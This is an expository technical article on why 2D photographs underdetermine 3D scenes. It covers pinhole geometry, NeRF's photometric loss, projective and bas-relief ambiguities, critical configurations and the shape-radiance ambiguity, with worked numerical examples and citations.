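# Underdetermination of 3D scenes by 2D images, and which scene model training selects

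## What does a photograph record, and when is a 3D model of it faithful?

A photograph records the colour of the light that reached the camera from each direction, but not how far that light travelled. Several different scenes can therefore fit the same photographs equally well, a problem called *underdetermination*. Many current reconstruction programs adjust a model of the scene until the pictures it produces match the photographs. Such a program always returns some model, but whether it resembles the scene depends on what the photographs leave open and on what else influences which model the program returns.

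### Where the depth goes

The textbook chapter *Pinhole Image Formation and linear perspective* starts with a sheet of white paper held up in a lit room. The paper shows no picture because every spot on it receives light from every object at once and averages it. A barrier with a tiny hole, placed in front of the paper, lets only one ray reach each spot, from one direction, so an upside-down image appears. A lens gathers more light than a pinhole, but to a first approximation its geometry is the same.

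Place the hole at the origin, with the Z axis pointing into the scene. A point of the scene then has a sideways position X, a height Y and a depth Z. The image forms at a distance f from the hole, the focal length. The ray from the point through the hole makes two triangles of the same shape, one in the scene with height Y and base Z, the other inside the camera with height y and base f. Equal shapes have equal ratios, so y/f = Y/Z, and the same goes for the width:

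x = fX/Z, y = fY/Z

(The equations ignore the inversion, as if the image plane stood in front of the hole.)

Moving the point along its ray multiplies X, Y and Z by the same number k. The k cancels, so x and y don't change, and every point on the ray lands on the same pixel.

Suppose a camera with a focal length of 50 mm photographs a post 1 m tall from 5 m away, with the post's foot on the camera's axis. The image of the post is 50 × 1/5 = 10 mm tall. A post 2 m tall at 10 m also produces an image 50 × 2/10 = 10 mm tall. If the second post is also twice as thick and has the same paint pattern at twice the size, the two pictures match in every pixel against a blank sky. Film crews use this effect. In the shots of Gandalf beside the hobbits in *The Lord of the Rings*, one actor is nearer to the camera than the other, and the audience mistakes the difference in distance for a difference in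 size.

A photograph lacks exactly one number for each pixel, the depth Z of the point shown there. Given Z, the point's other coordinates are X = xZ/f and Y = yZ/f, which is how a depth camera converts its readings into points in space. The textbook chapter *Structure from motion* calls the missing depth a one-parameter ambiguity. Because every pixel has this ambiguity, a picture of 1008 by 756 pixels leaves 762,048 depths unknown.

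Knowledge from outside the photograph can resolve some of the ambiguity. *Structure from motion* mentions parallel lines and flat surfaces, which make it possible to reconstruct simple shapes. For the posts, it would be enough to know that both stand on the same level field and that the photographer held the camera at eye height, because the foot of the nearer post would then appear lower in the frame.

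The usual remedy is a second photograph from a different position. The *camera pose* is the camera's position and orientation when it took the picture, described by six numbers, three for each. (A *calibrated camera* is one whose focal length and other internal parameters are known.) If the photographer steps 1 m to the side, the image of the near post shifts by 50 × 1/5 = 10 mm and the image of the far one by only 5 mm, so two scenes that gave identical first photographs give different second ones. Turning the camera on the spot would not help, because two pictures taken from one position can be warped into each other whatever the depths are. For the same reason, a panorama stitched together on a tripod carries no depth information.

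### Render, compare, adjust

A *scene model* is any representation, explicit or hidden in a network, from which a program can produce views of a scene. *Recent Advances and Trends in Learning-based 3D Representations* (Schockaert, Laga and colleagues, 2026) treats all such models as functions that a program can query. For example, a program might supply a position in space and get back whether anything is there and what colour it is. A mesh of triangles gives the result from a stored list of corners, while a neural field computes it with a network.

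The best-known method for fitting a neural field to photographs is *NeRF* (Mildenhall, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2020). Its network takes a position and a viewing direction and returns a colour and a density, which acts like an opacity. Fitting the network repeats three steps.

1. Render. The program picks a pixel in one of the photographs, follows its ray into the model, samples the model at 64 points along the ray and then at 128 more, concentrated where the first pass found visible material, and blends the results into one colour.
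2. Compare. It subtracts that colour from the colour in the photograph and squares the difference.
3. Adjust. Because the whole rendering step is differentiable, calculus gives, for every weight in the network, the direction of change that would shrink the error. The program moves all the weights a little that way.

Mildenhall and colleagues ran this for 100,000 to 300,000 rounds of 4,096 rays each, which took one to two days per scene on a single graphics processor.

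The quantity that shrinks is the *photometric loss*, the difference between the colours a model renders and the colours in the photographs. *NoPe-NeRF* (2022) gives it in one line:

L = Σᵢ ‖Iᵢ − Îᵢ‖²

Here Iᵢ is the i-th photograph and Îᵢ is the model's rendering from the same camera pose. The formula has no term for depth or shape, so a model that renders all the right colours has a loss of zero, like the true scene, even if all its depths are wrong. Mildenhall and colleagues wrote that minimising the error across many views "encourages" the network to place density where the real scene has its content. This is a claim about how training tends to go, and the formula does not imply it. Their comparison with earlier methods did not measure it either, since every score in that comparison compares one image with another.

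A *held-out view* is a photograph kept back from training and used to test what the model renders from that position. Mildenhall and colleagues had 20 to 62 phone pictures of each real scene and held out one in eight. Held-out views reveal failures that don't show up in the training loss. On computer-generated scenes, cutting the training images from 100 to 25 lowered the average score on held-out views from 31.0 to 27.8 decibels, roughly doubling the squared colour error.

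A poor score on a held-out view does not show what went wrong. For the real scenes, a separate program estimated the camera poses from the same pictures, so a blurred rendering could be due to a bad shape or a bad pose. The physicist Pierre Duhem described this problem a century ago. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* explains his view that a failed prediction shows that something is wrong in a group of assumptions, but not which one is wrong. A good score is also limited, because a held-out view is one more photograph, usually taken from somewhere among the others, and cannot distinguish two models that would give the same picture there.

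The choice between the two must then depend on something other than the photographs. A *prior* is any preference among equally good fits that comes from the architecture, the training procedure, an added penalty or earlier data. Some priors are deliberate, but many are side effects of how a program is built. NeRF has both kinds. Its designers chose to make density depend only on position, so that a wall cannot be solid from one side and absent from the other, while colour can also depend on viewing direction. They did not choose the tendency of deep networks to learn smooth, slowly varying functions, which blurred their early results so badly that they had to re-encode the input coordinates to recover fine detail.

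### Three ways for two models to differ

A set of photographs underdetermines a scene if more than one scene would have produced exactly those images. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has an example with the same structure, in which someone spent $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. That rules out six oranges, but it leaves one orange with eight apples, two with six, and so on. Photographs also rule out an enormous number of scenes and may still leave many. How much this matters depends on how the remaining scenes differ.

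Some models of a scene differ only by convention. They may place the origin at the first camera or in the corner of the room, count height upwards or downwards, and measure in metres or feet, but relabelling the coordinates makes them coincide. The unit of length is the least obvious of these conventions. A 1 m post 5 m away, photographed before and after a 1 m sidestep, gives the same *pair* of photographs as a 2 m post 10 m away with a 2 m sidestep, because the image shifts by 10 mm in both cases. Doubling every length, including the camera's path, changes no pixel, so if nobody measured the sidestep, the two scenes cannot be told apart from the photographs. As long as the model's numbers carry no unit, choosing between them is only a choice of unit. Saying that the post is 2 m tall adds a claim that these photographs do not support.

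Other models differ in a way that another photograph would reveal, as with the two posts seen from one spot. Similarly, if no photograph shows the back of a house, one model may put a flat wall there and another a conservatory, and both will fit the existing pictures equally well.

Some real differences between scenes would not show in any photograph. A sealed steel box looks the same full or empty. Even visible surfaces can be ambiguous, because a radiance field (a scene model that gives each point an opacity and a colour that may depend on viewing direction) can contain a wrong surface and still produce the correct colour for each camera. Whether a difference can be detected also depends on which photographs count as possible. A grey patch on a wall may be paint or the shadow of something outside every frame. Moving the lamp will settle which it is, but taking new pictures of the wall under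 the same light will not.

Philosophers of science similarly distinguish theories that today's evidence leaves undecided from those that all possible evidence would leave undecided. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls these transient and permanent underdetermination. It also reports the philosopher Larry Laudan's complaint that writers who draw radical conclusions about the limits of evidence have often established only a weak form of underdetermination, then reasoned as if they had established the strong one. It is easy to make this mistake about images, for example by arguing that a system trained on pictures cannot contain depth because pictures are flat. That argument applies a fact about one photograph to any number of them.

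A scene model is *faithful* if it matches the real scene except for differences of convention. It is *arbitrary* if it fits the photographs as well as a faithful model would but differs from the scene in more than convention, whether or not another photograph could reveal the difference. Both words apply to individual parts of a model, so a model can be faithful about the front of the house and arbitrary about the back. A model can be right about the inside of the steel box only by luck or because of a good prior. No reconstruction is exact, so "matches" means to within some error, perhaps a centimetre for a room.

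### Models with no shape to inspect

Checking a mesh is simple in principle, because one can measure the real object with a laser scanner and compare the two. A scene stored in network weights is harder to check, and Mildenhall and colleagues listed reasoning about the failures of such a model as an open problem. Even so, a NeRF returns a density for any point in space, so anyone can find an error such as a large density in the middle of an empty room.

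Other networks have no explicit 3D shape to inspect. For example, a network might take a few photographs, or the last frames of a video, together with a camera movement, and output the next picture. Between input and output it has only long lists of numbers, none labelled as a surface or a distance, and it is an open question whether anything in them should be called a scene. Since there is no explicit shape to compare with the real one, we have to define "faithful" by what an investigator can read from the network and by what the network does.

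The standard way to read a quantity such as depth or camera pose from a network's internal features is to train a *probe*, a smaller network that predicts the quantity from those features. The larger network is frozen, meaning that training the probe doesn't change it. If the probe's depths match the real ones on scenes it wasn't trained on, up to a convention such as the unit of length, then the features carry information about depth.

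We can test the network's behavior by having it render a walk past the two posts and measuring how far each post shifts in the pictures. For a sidestep of 1 m, the near post should shift twice as far as the far one (a ratio of 10 mm to 5 mm). If a post leaves the frame, the same post should reappear when the camera swings back. A network that passes on many such paths behaves as though it held one solid scene of the right shape.

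The two tests can disagree. A network's features may contain depth information that the network doesn't use to generate images, or it may generate consistent images from an internal representation that a small probe cannot decode. A network that passes both tests has a much stronger claim to being faithful than one that passes only one, though the tests still cover only some quantities and some camera paths.

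Given these definitions, the main question is what determines which model training returns when several fit the photographs equally well, and whether that model is the true one. For a few restricted set-ups, *identifiability* theorems guarantee that the data and the training objective determine the hidden variables up to stated symmetries. In all other cases, we need geometry to work out how many models fit equally well, and experiments to see which of them training finds.

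## Which ambiguities remain when more photographs are taken?

Most programs that recover a scene from several photographs begin by matching points. They find a point in one picture, such as a window corner, then look for it in the others, and repeat this for hundreds or thousands of points. From the matched positions they calculate where the cameras stood and where the points lie, which is called *structure from motion*. Such a program supplied the camera poses for the NeRF experiments on real scenes. A model fitted to colours alone has an additional ambiguity, because it can have the wrong shape and still match the photographs if its colours change with viewing direction. But some ambiguities remain even with perfect point matches, the best case for reconstruction.

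### Distortions that an unknown camera can hide

We can write a scene point as four numbers, **X** = (X, Y, Z, 1), where multiplying all four by the same nonzero number represents the same point. A camera is a 3 × 4 matrix P. Multiplying P by **X** gives three numbers, and dividing the first two by the third gives the point's position in the picture. For a pinhole camera at the origin with focal length f, the three numbers are fX, fY and Z, so x = fX/Z and y = fY/Z.

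Now take any 4×4 matrix H that has an inverse. Replace every camera P by PH and every point **X** by H⁻¹**X**. The H and its inverse cancel:

(PH)(H⁻¹**X**) = P**X**

If the cameras are uncalibrated, a *projective transformation* can change the scene, with the cameras adjusted to match, and leave every photograph the same, however many are taken. Such a transformation keeps straight lines straight and flat surfaces flat, but it can alter lengths and angles and make parallel lines meet. Faugeras (1992), in *What Can Be Seen in Three Dimensions with an Uncalibrated Stereo Rig*, and Hartley (1992), in *Stereo from Uncalibrated Cameras*, showed that photographs from uncalibrated cameras determine a scene only up to a projective transformation. Triggs (1998), in *Projective Stereo vision*, credits the two papers with starting a burst of research and mentions a 1968 paper by Thompson that had gone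 unnoticed.

The two posts from before show how much this allows. One is 1 m tall and 5 m away, the other 2 m tall and 10 m away, and when the photographer steps 1 m to the side, their images shift by 10 mm and 5 mm. Dividing all three coordinates of every point by 1 + Z/10, with Z in metres, makes the near post 0.67 m tall and 3.33 m away, and the far one 1 m tall and 5 m away. In the first photograph, both images are still 10 mm tall. After the sidestep, they should shift by 15 mm and 10 mm, both 5 mm too far. But if the second camera's sensor sits 5 mm off-centre behind its lens, the whole picture moves back by 5 mm, and the second photograph matches too.

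This changes the scene's shape, not just its units. The far post was twice as tall as the near one and is now only one and a half times as tall, and a pair of rails running straight away from the camera would converge in the distorted scene. More photographs from uncalibrated cameras don't rule out the distortion, because each new camera's internal parameters can be chosen to make its photograph match the distorted scene. A held-out view doesn't reveal the distortion either if the program is allowed to fit that camera's internal parameters.

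Anyone who knows that the lens sits in front of the middle of the sensor can reject the distorted posts. More generally, calibration rules out such distortions. Suppose the first camera is at the origin and the second has rotation R and translation t. If we ignore changes that only rotate, shift or rescale the whole scene, a distortion turns R into R + tcᵀ, where c is a vector of three numbers that describe the distortion. For a calibrated camera, this sum must still be a rotation, up to sign. That happens only when c is zero or takes one other value, which can be rejected because it puts the scene behind one of the two cameras. Calibrated photographs therefore leave only rotation, translation and scale undetermined, and these are differences of convention that a faithful model may have.

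Photographers often know something about their camera's settings without knowing them fully. The matrix H has 15 adjustable numbers (16 entries, less an overall factor). Seven describe rotation, translation and scale, and the other eight describe distortions of shape. As *Minimal Perspective Autocalibration* (2024) explains, two photographs taken with the same unknown settings supply five constraints on H, which leaves three to find from other facts about the camera. A third photograph with the same settings normally removes the need for those facts. Measured landmarks can also determine H, and Hartley (2013), in *Projective Reconstruction*, puts the minimum at five points with known coordinates.

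Faugeras wrote that computer vision might have been "slightly overdoing it" in its pursuit of metric information, since robots mostly need relative information. That may be so for some tasks. For example, a projective reconstruction is enough to check whether four points lie on one plane. But it does not show whether a corner is square or which of two posts is taller, so it is not a faithful model of the scene.

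### Counting measurements against unknowns

Each point gives two measurements in each photograph, so n points in m photographs give 2mn. Each point has three unknown coordinates. An uncalibrated camera has 11 unknowns, because its matrix has 12 entries and an overall factor makes no difference, while a calibrated camera has only the six numbers of its pose. From the total we subtract the 15 or seven numbers that no photograph can supply. For two or more photographs, the measurements can determine the rest only if

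2mn ≥ 11m + 3n − 15 (uncalibrated)

2mn ≥ 6m + 3n − 7 (calibrated)

Each new point adds three unknowns. A single photograph supplies only two measurements of it, so adding points widens the shortfall, but two photographs supply four, one more than the point needs. Putting m = 2 into the formulas gives 4n ≥ 3n + 7, or at least seven points, for uncalibrated cameras, and 4n ≥ 3n + 5, or at least five points, for calibrated ones. *Structure and Motion from Multiframes* (2018) works through the calibrated case. Four points in two photographs give 17 unknowns and only 16 measurements. Adding a fifth point brings both counts to 20, while adding a third photograph of the original four points gives 23 unknowns and 24 measurements. A hundred points in two calibrated photographs give 95 more measurements than unknowns.

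A balanced count still may not give a single answer. The equation x² = 4 has one unknown, and both 2 and −2 solve it. The same thing happens with seven matches between two uncalibrated photographs. A point in one picture could lie anywhere along a ray, and that ray appears in the other picture as a line, so the matching point must be somewhere on this line. Hartley expresses the condition as

x′ᵀFx = 0

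where x and x′ are the positions in the two pictures and F, the *fundamental matrix*, is a 3×3 matrix that depends only on the cameras. F has nine entries, of which only eight matter because of the overall factor. Each match supplies one linear equation, so eight matches in general position fix F and with it the scene, up to a projective transformation. Seven matches leave a family F = aF₁ + bF₂. A valid F must also have determinant zero, which gives a cubic equation for the ratio of a to b, and a cubic has one or three real solutions. Seven perfect matches can therefore fit three different scenes exactly. An eighth match normally eliminates the two false ones.

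Five matches between two calibrated photographs give a polynomial of degree ten, so up to ten camera movements may fit. If the two cameras share an unknown focal length, the minimum rises to six matches, and *Snapshot of Algebraic Vision* (2022) lists 15 solutions, some of which may be complex and correspond to no real scene. Kiehn, Ahlbäck and Kohn (2025), in *PLMP*, classified all the minimal problems for uncalibrated cameras that view points and lines with nothing hidden. They found 291 problems, of which 73 have a unique solution, and the most solutions any of them has is 114. Programs solve such small problems repeatedly on random sets of matches, looking for a set without a false match, and then use the remaining matches to choose among the solutions.

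### Layouts that defeat the count

The inequalities count every measurement as new information, but some measurements follow from others. Kiehn and colleagues give the example of four points on a straight line. The positions of three of them in both pictures, and of the fourth in the first picture, determine where the fourth appears in the second, so matching the fourth point seems to provide another equation but adds no information.

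If a camera only turns on the spot, as when taking a panorama, its pictures don't determine the depth of any point. For a calibrated camera, the vector from the second position to a point is RxZ + t, where x is the point's direction in the first picture, Z is its depth, and R and t are the camera's rotation and translation between pictures. When t = 0, changing Z changes the vector's length but not its direction, so the point appears in the same place in the second picture whatever its depth. Any sideways step removes this ambiguity in principle, but if the step is very short, a small matching error causes a large error in depth.

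Flat scenes are a less severe case. Eight numbers describe how one picture of a wall maps onto another, so four matched points fix the mapping and further matches on the wall only confirm it. Two uncalibrated cameras have seven unknowns between them, and the position of the wall adds three. Eight numbers can't fix ten unknowns, so two remain free however much detail the wall has. Matching two points off the wall determines them. With calibrated cameras, the seven unknowns drop to five, which leaves eight unknowns for eight numbers, but up to two combinations of wall slant and camera movement may still fit.

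Some curved layouts, called *critical*, also have two genuinely different reconstructions. A scene point is consistent with a false pair of cameras, with fundamental matrix G, if its images x and x′ in the true cameras satisfy x′ᵀGx = 0. Both x and x′ are linear in the point's coordinates, so the equation has degree two and its solutions form a *quadric*, a type of surface that includes cylinders, cones and the shape of a cooling tower. The true camera centres also lie on this quadric. Two views can be ambiguous only if all the points and both camera centres lie on a quadric made up of straight lines, as a cooling tower is. *Projective Variety Recovery from Unknown Linear Projections* (2025) traces this result to Krames in 1941 and to a modern version by Maybank.

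More photographs shrink the set of critical layouts, because the points must lie on one such surface for every pair of cameras, and these surfaces usually meet only in a curve. Bråtelund (2024), in *A Classification of Critical Configurations for any Number of Projective Views*, showed that with three cameras the critical points tend to lie on curves of degree at most four, and that most of these layouts remain critical when suitably placed cameras are added. He also gave a counterexample to the main theorem for four or more views in an earlier classification by Hartley and Kahl.

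Few people will photograph points that all lie exactly on such a curve. Bråtelund notes that critical layouts rarely occur when data are plentiful and that noise alone should be enough to avoid them. Near-critical layouts still cause trouble in practice, because reconstruction becomes less stable as a layout approaches a critical one. They are much more likely when there are only a few matches.

### Depth reversal

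When an object is small compared with its distance, as in a telephoto picture, the rays from it to the camera are almost parallel. In the limit, known as *orthographic projection*, depth drops out and x = X, y = Y. Turning the object by an angle θ about a vertical axis gives a second picture in which

x′ = X cos θ + Z sin θ

Reversing the sign of every depth Z and of the rotation angle θ leaves the image coordinate x′ unchanged, because the two minus signs cancel. An object turning one way therefore produces the same pictures as its depth-reversed copy turning the other way. This is the ambiguity of the Necker cube, a line drawing of a wire cube in which either of two faces can appear to be in front. Taking more photographs of the cube as it turns does not resolve the ambiguity as long as the rays are parallel.

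The argument holds for rotations about any axis. In the notation of *C3DPO* (2019), orthographic cameras M and points X give the same pictures as MA⁻¹ and AX for any invertible 3×3 matrix A, which has nine adjustable numbers. Cameras can only rotate, which rules out nearly all the matrices that change the shape but still allows the mirror matrix that reverses depth.

Two orthographic photographs leave even more ambiguity. For any angle θ other than zero or a half-turn, setting Z = (x′ − X cos θ)/sin θ for every point matches both pictures perfectly, so there is a continuous family of possible shapes, one for each angle. Counting measurements and unknowns does not reveal this ambiguity. Four points give 16 of each, but *A structure from motion inequality* (2007) points out that the deformations remain however many points one adds. A third picture from another angle normally fixes θ except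 for its sign.

Perspective makes it possible to tell which face of a real cube is nearer, because the nearer face looks larger. If the cube has 1 m edges and its front face is 100 m away, the back face looks 1% smaller, a difference of two pixels when the cube appears 200 pixels wide. Solid objects are easier to interpret because the front hides the back.

### A scale for every moving object

The layouts so far assumed that nothing in the scene moved between photographs. Suppose a person films a street while walking, and a car drives past. A program can treat the car as a separate rigid object and use points matched on it across frames to recover its shape and its path relative to the camera. But the car has its own unknown scale. If it were twice as large and, in every frame, twice as far from the camera along the same rays, the film would be identical.

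The unknown scale of the whole scene is only a choice of units, such as metres or feet, but the car's size relative to the street is a fact about the world. Once the program has chosen a unit for the street, the car could still be 4 m long and 10 m away or 8 m long and 20 m away, and longer films of the same kind would not reveal which. If the real car is the smaller one and is parked, then when the camera moves 1 m to the right, the larger car would have to slide 1 m to the left to produce the same images. Ruling out this seemingly absurd motion requires a prior belief about how cars move.

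Other parts of the picture may help. The car's wheels touch the road, which has the same scale as the rest of the street. If the car passes in front of a house, it must be closer than the house. The cleanest remedy is a second camera that takes its picture at the same instant from a known relative position, so nothing moves between the two photographs. Without it, the problem gets worse as motion becomes less rigid. If every point moves independently, as in a swarm of insects, each frame of a film is as ambiguous as a single photograph.

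### Shape from shading and the bas-relief ambiguity

A matt surface is brighter where it faces the light, so brightness also gives information about shape. Belhumeur, Kriegman and Yuille (1999) proved in *The Bas-Relief Ambiguity* that many photographs from a fixed camera, each with the lamp in a different place, still can't fully determine a statue's shape if the directions and strengths of the lights are unknown.

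Let f(x, y) be the height of the surface towards a distant camera, and let f_x and f_y be its slopes in the two directions. The vector N = (−f_x, −f_y, 1) then sticks straight out of the surface. Let s point towards a distant lamp, with a length equal to the lamp's strength, and let ρ be the *albedo*, the fraction of light that the surface reflects. A matt surface has brightness

I = ρ (N · s)/|N|

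Now replace the height f by λf + μx + νy, with λ greater than zero. The number λ flattens or stretches the relief, while μ and ν tilt it. The slopes become λf_x + μ and λf_y + ν. At the same time, move the lamp from (s₁, s₂, s₃) to (s₁, s₂, μs₁ + νs₂ + λs₃). When we multiply out the new N · s, the terms with μ and ν cancel and the result is λ times the old one. The remaining difference is a factor at each point, which new paint can absorb:

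ρ_new = ρ |N_new|/(λ|N|)

This paint does not depend on where the lamp was, so one repainted, flattened surface reproduces the pictures for every position of the lamp, provided that each lamp moves by the rule above. It also works for any number of lamps at once, because their light adds up.

Shadows don't reveal the flattening. Suppose a nose sticks out 2 cm and a lamp shines at 45° to the wall behind it, so the shadow is 2 cm long. If the nose is flattened to 1 cm and the lamp is lowered to about 27°, where the tangent is half as large, the shadow is still 2 cm long. Leonardo da Vinci criticised reliefs because their shadows look foreshortened. Belhumeur and colleagues reply that this is true if the lamp stays in the same position, but that some other position gives the right shadows. They also proved that, for convex objects, no other change of shape preserves the whole set of pictures.

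The new paint is often hard to notice. When λ is one half, a 45° slope needs paint about 21% darker than the level parts. Belhumeur and colleagues rendered a laser-scanned head with its relief scaled by factors from 0.5 to 1.5 and the paint left unchanged. They could not see the differences in shape from the front. When they flattened the relief by a factor of ten, the shading revealed the change.

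If the albedo is known to be uniform, or the lamps are known to have equal strength, only the true surface and its mirror image in depth remain from the continuous family of possible surfaces, and cast shadows can distinguish the two. Glossy highlights and light that bounces from one part of the object to another also differ between the true and the flattened shape, though Belhumeur and colleagues suspected that these cues may be too weak for a human observer.

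A single photograph can leave a few more candidate shapes even when the paint is uniform. *From Shading to Local Shape* (Xiong, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2013) studies small patches whose height is a quadratic function of position. The shading of such a patch generally fits one shape if the light is known, and up to four, in two convex/concave pairs, if it is unknown. The four can look very different. *Characterizing Ambiguity in Light Source Invariant Shape from Shading* (Kunsberg and Zucker, 2018) gives an example in which a sphere and a saddle produce the same shading pattern under different lights.

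### Moving the camera around a relief

Viewers cannot tell a good bas-relief from a fully rounded object by moving their heads slightly. When an object turns by a small angle θ, the formula for its image becomes x′ ≈ X + θZ, so the shift depends only on the product of angle and depth. A sculpted head flattened to half its depth looks the same as the original if it turns twice as far. Belhumeur and colleagues showed that under parallel rays this ambiguity in λ is exact for infinitesimal movements. Under perspective, the images contain the information needed to recover the relief, but the estimate is very sensitive to noise when the movement is small.

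Larger camera movements around the statue remove the bas-relief ambiguity, which is severe when the camera is fixed and only the lighting changes. Two orthographic photographs still leave a one-parameter family of shapes, as above, and three remove this ambiguity except for depth reversal. Two perspective photographs from calibrated cameras determine the shape up to scale.

The *hollow-face illusion* is an everyday example. People who look at the inside of a mask usually see an ordinary face that bulges towards them, lit from the opposite side. When the mask turns, they see it turn the wrong way, as with the reversed wire cube. Bas and Smith (2017), in *What does 2D geometric information really tell us about 3D face shape?*, describe the illusion as a binary version of the bas-relief ambiguity. It corresponds to a negative λ in the formula, for which the lit areas can match but the cast shadows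 may not. Both a hollow and a bulging face fit the photographs, and people's experience with faces leads them to see the bulging one, which in this case is wrong.

The same kind of knowledge can also give the right answer. Bas and Smith mention a method by Georghiades and colleagues (2001) that assumes faces are symmetrical, that the forehead and chin are at about the same depth, and that the depth of a face is about twice the distance between the eyes. These assumptions fix the three free numbers μ, ν and λ, which are the sideways tilt, the forward tilt and the amount of relief. The assumptions are less accurate for less typical faces, and real faces vary enough to matter. Bas and Smith compared portraits taken from 60 cm and 490 cm and scaled to the same distance between the eyes. On average, the layout of features differed less between two people at the same distance than between two pictures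 of one person at different distances. Knowing that the object is a face therefore does not determine its exact shape from a single uncalibrated photograph, but photographs from further viewpoints reduce or remove the remaining ambiguity.

### Causes and remedies

| Ambiguity | What causes it | What removes it | Only a convention? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin and axes | Pictures carry no coordinate system | Choosing one, or measured landmarks | Yes |
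| Overall scale | Enlarging the scene and the camera's path together changes no pixel | One measured length | Yes, until someone attaches a unit |
| Projective distortion | Unknown internal camera parameters | Calibration, constant settings over several views, or five measured points | No |
| A few separate solutions | Barely enough matches | More matches | No |
| All depths unknown | The camera only turns on the spot | A sideways step | No |
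| Camera positions uncertain in front of a wall | All points lie on one plane | Points off the plane; calibration leaves at most two solutions | No |
| Two reconstructions of a curved layout | Points and cameras lie on a critical surface or curve | Points off it, or cameras placed elsewhere | No |
| Stretching in depth from two distant views | Parallel rays and an unknown angle of turn | A third view from another angle, or visible perspective | No |
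| Depth reversal | Parallel rays | Visible perspective, or one part hiding another | No |
| Size and distance of a moving object | The object moves independently of the scene | A simultaneous second view, or contact with the ground | No |
| Bas-relief flattening and tilt | One viewpoint and unknown distant lights | Known paint or lamp strengths (except for the sign of depth), or clearly different viewpoints | No |
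| Hollow or bulging face | Shading fits both if the light is unknown | Cast shadows, a known light, or clearly different viewpoints with visible perspective | No |

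## Can a wrong shape reproduce every photograph?

Once NeRF has the camera poses, it fits the scene using colours alone, without matched points to identify which pixels in different photographs show the same window corner. A wrong shape can therefore go undetected if its colours compensate for the error.

### From a radiance field to a pixel

*SCADE* (2023) describes each point of a radiance field as a tiny particle that has some opacity and emits different amounts of light in different directions. NeRF represents the opacity by a density σ and the light by a colour c, and only c can depend on the viewing direction.

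To calculate a pixel, the program follows a ray from the camera and adds up what it meets. If t is the distance travelled and D is the far end of the ray, the pixel's colour is

C = ∫₀ᴰ T(t) σ(t) c(t) dt + T(D) c_bg

T(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ σ(s) ds)

Tagliasacchi and Mildenhall (2022), in *Volume Rendering Digest (for NeRF)*, interpret T(t) and σ(t) dt as probabilities. The *transmittance* T(t) is the chance that the ray reaches t without hitting a particle. The ray survives a short step dt with chance 1 − σ dt, and multiplying these chances over all the steps up to t gives the exponential. σ(t) dt is the chance of a hit in the next short step. The product T(t) σ(t) dt is therefore the chance that the ray stops in that step, and c(t) is the colour at that point. The last term covers rays that reach the far end without a hit and take the background colour c_bg. The pixel's colour is thus an average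 over all the places where its ray might stop.

In practice, programs cut the ray into short segments with constant density and colour. A segment of length δ stops a fraction α = 1 − exp(−σδ) of the light that reaches it, and the integral becomes a sum of terms Tαc, one for each segment. (Gaussian splatting, which builds the field from soft coloured blobs, blends them with the same kind of sum.)

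Different scenes can give the same average. Suppose a pixel has brightness 0.5, where 0 is black and 1 is white. An opaque grey surface at 2 m would produce it, with α = 1 and c = 0.5. So would a half-transparent white film at 1 m with a black wall behind it at 3 m. The film contributes 0.5 × 1 and the wall contributes 0.5 × 0, for a total of 0.5. A film 1 cm thick lets half the light through if its density is 69 per metre, because exp(−0.69) is about 0.5.

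A depth map may not reveal the difference either. In *Learning Neural Radiance Fields from Multi-View Geometry*, Orsingher, Zani and colleagues (2022) calculate a pixel's depth with the same weighted average, using distances instead of colours. For the film at 1 m and the wall at 3 m, this gives 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2 m. That is the depth of the grey surface, although the scene with the film and the wall has nothing at 2 m.

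Such films also occur in practice. *ERF* (2022) compares the exponential formula with a simpler one that stores each point's opacity directly. The exponential formula tended to produce blurry, semi-transparent results where the real surfaces were opaque, while the simpler one consistently helped to recover solid surfaces.

A second photograph can separate the two scenes if they contain a feature that can be tracked between photographs. Suppose the black wall has a white stripe, and the grey surface has a narrower stripe that looks the same in the first photograph. If the photographer uses a 50 mm lens and steps 1 m to the side, the stripe on the grey surface shifts by 50 × 1/2 = 25 mm and the one on the wall by about 17 mm. Even without the stripes, a camera placed 1.5 m along the ray, beyond the film, would record black in one scene and grey in the other.

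Without the stripe, the photograph taken after the sidestep is identical to the first if the film and the wall are both uniform and their edges stay out of frame. A steep viewing angle does distinguish the film from the grey surface, because a ray at 60° to the perpendicular travels twice as far through the film. The film then stops three quarters of the light, and the brightness rises from 0.5 to 0.75. But an opaque grey sheet at 1 m would look like the grey surface at 2 m from any angle, provided its edges don't show. The film can also match the grey surface if its colour may change with direction. If it is white when seen head-on and two thirds as bright at 60°, the brightness at 60° is 0.75 × 2/3 = 0.5.

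### Painting the photographs onto a sphere

Zhang, Riegler and colleagues (2020), in *NeRF++*, pushed this freedom of colour to its extreme. Their construction works for any set of photographs with known camera poses:

1. Make the surface of a sphere opaque and leave the rest of space empty.
2. For each pixel in each photograph, follow its ray to the point where it meets the sphere.
3. Give that point the colour of the pixel, but only as seen from that direction.

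Rendering from one of the original camera poses casts the same rays and returns the same pixels, so the photometric loss is zero. Any surface that intersects all the rays would work as well as a sphere. A wrong shape can therefore reproduce the photographs if its colours may vary freely with viewing direction, which is called the *shape-radiance ambiguity*.

The sphere can match photographs taken from different directions if the colour of each spot on it can change with the viewing direction. If three cameras look at the same spot on the sphere, their rays in the real scene would have continued past it to three different places on the object, which might be red, yellow and grey. A spot with a single colour could match at most one of the photographs, but a spot that is red from the left, yellow from the front and grey from the right matches all three. *Addressing the Shape-Radiance Ambiguity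 in View-Dependent Radiance Fields* (Rasmuson, Sintorn and Assarsson, 2022) illustrates a similar case.

More photographs don't help, because every new measurement comes with a new unknown. In the counting argument for matched points, a second photograph of a point added two measurements and no new unknowns about the point. Here each pixel adds three measurements (its red, green and blue values), but the sphere can match them with three numbers that no other pixel has fixed, the colour of one point in one direction.

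Zhang and colleagues also checked that a NeRF can represent such a solution. They used 50 computer-generated images of a bulldozer, taken from random viewpoints on a hemisphere. They trained the density to form a sphere and the colours to match the images, with three network layers to handle the effect of viewing direction. The renderings showed the bulldozer very well from the training viewpoints but clearly failed from new ones. Zhang and colleagues show this result in pictures, without scores.

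The experiment proves that the wrong solution exists and that a network of this kind can represent it. It does not show that ordinary training would find that solution, because the experimenters put the sphere in place themselves. Training usually avoids it, and the experiment does not explain why.

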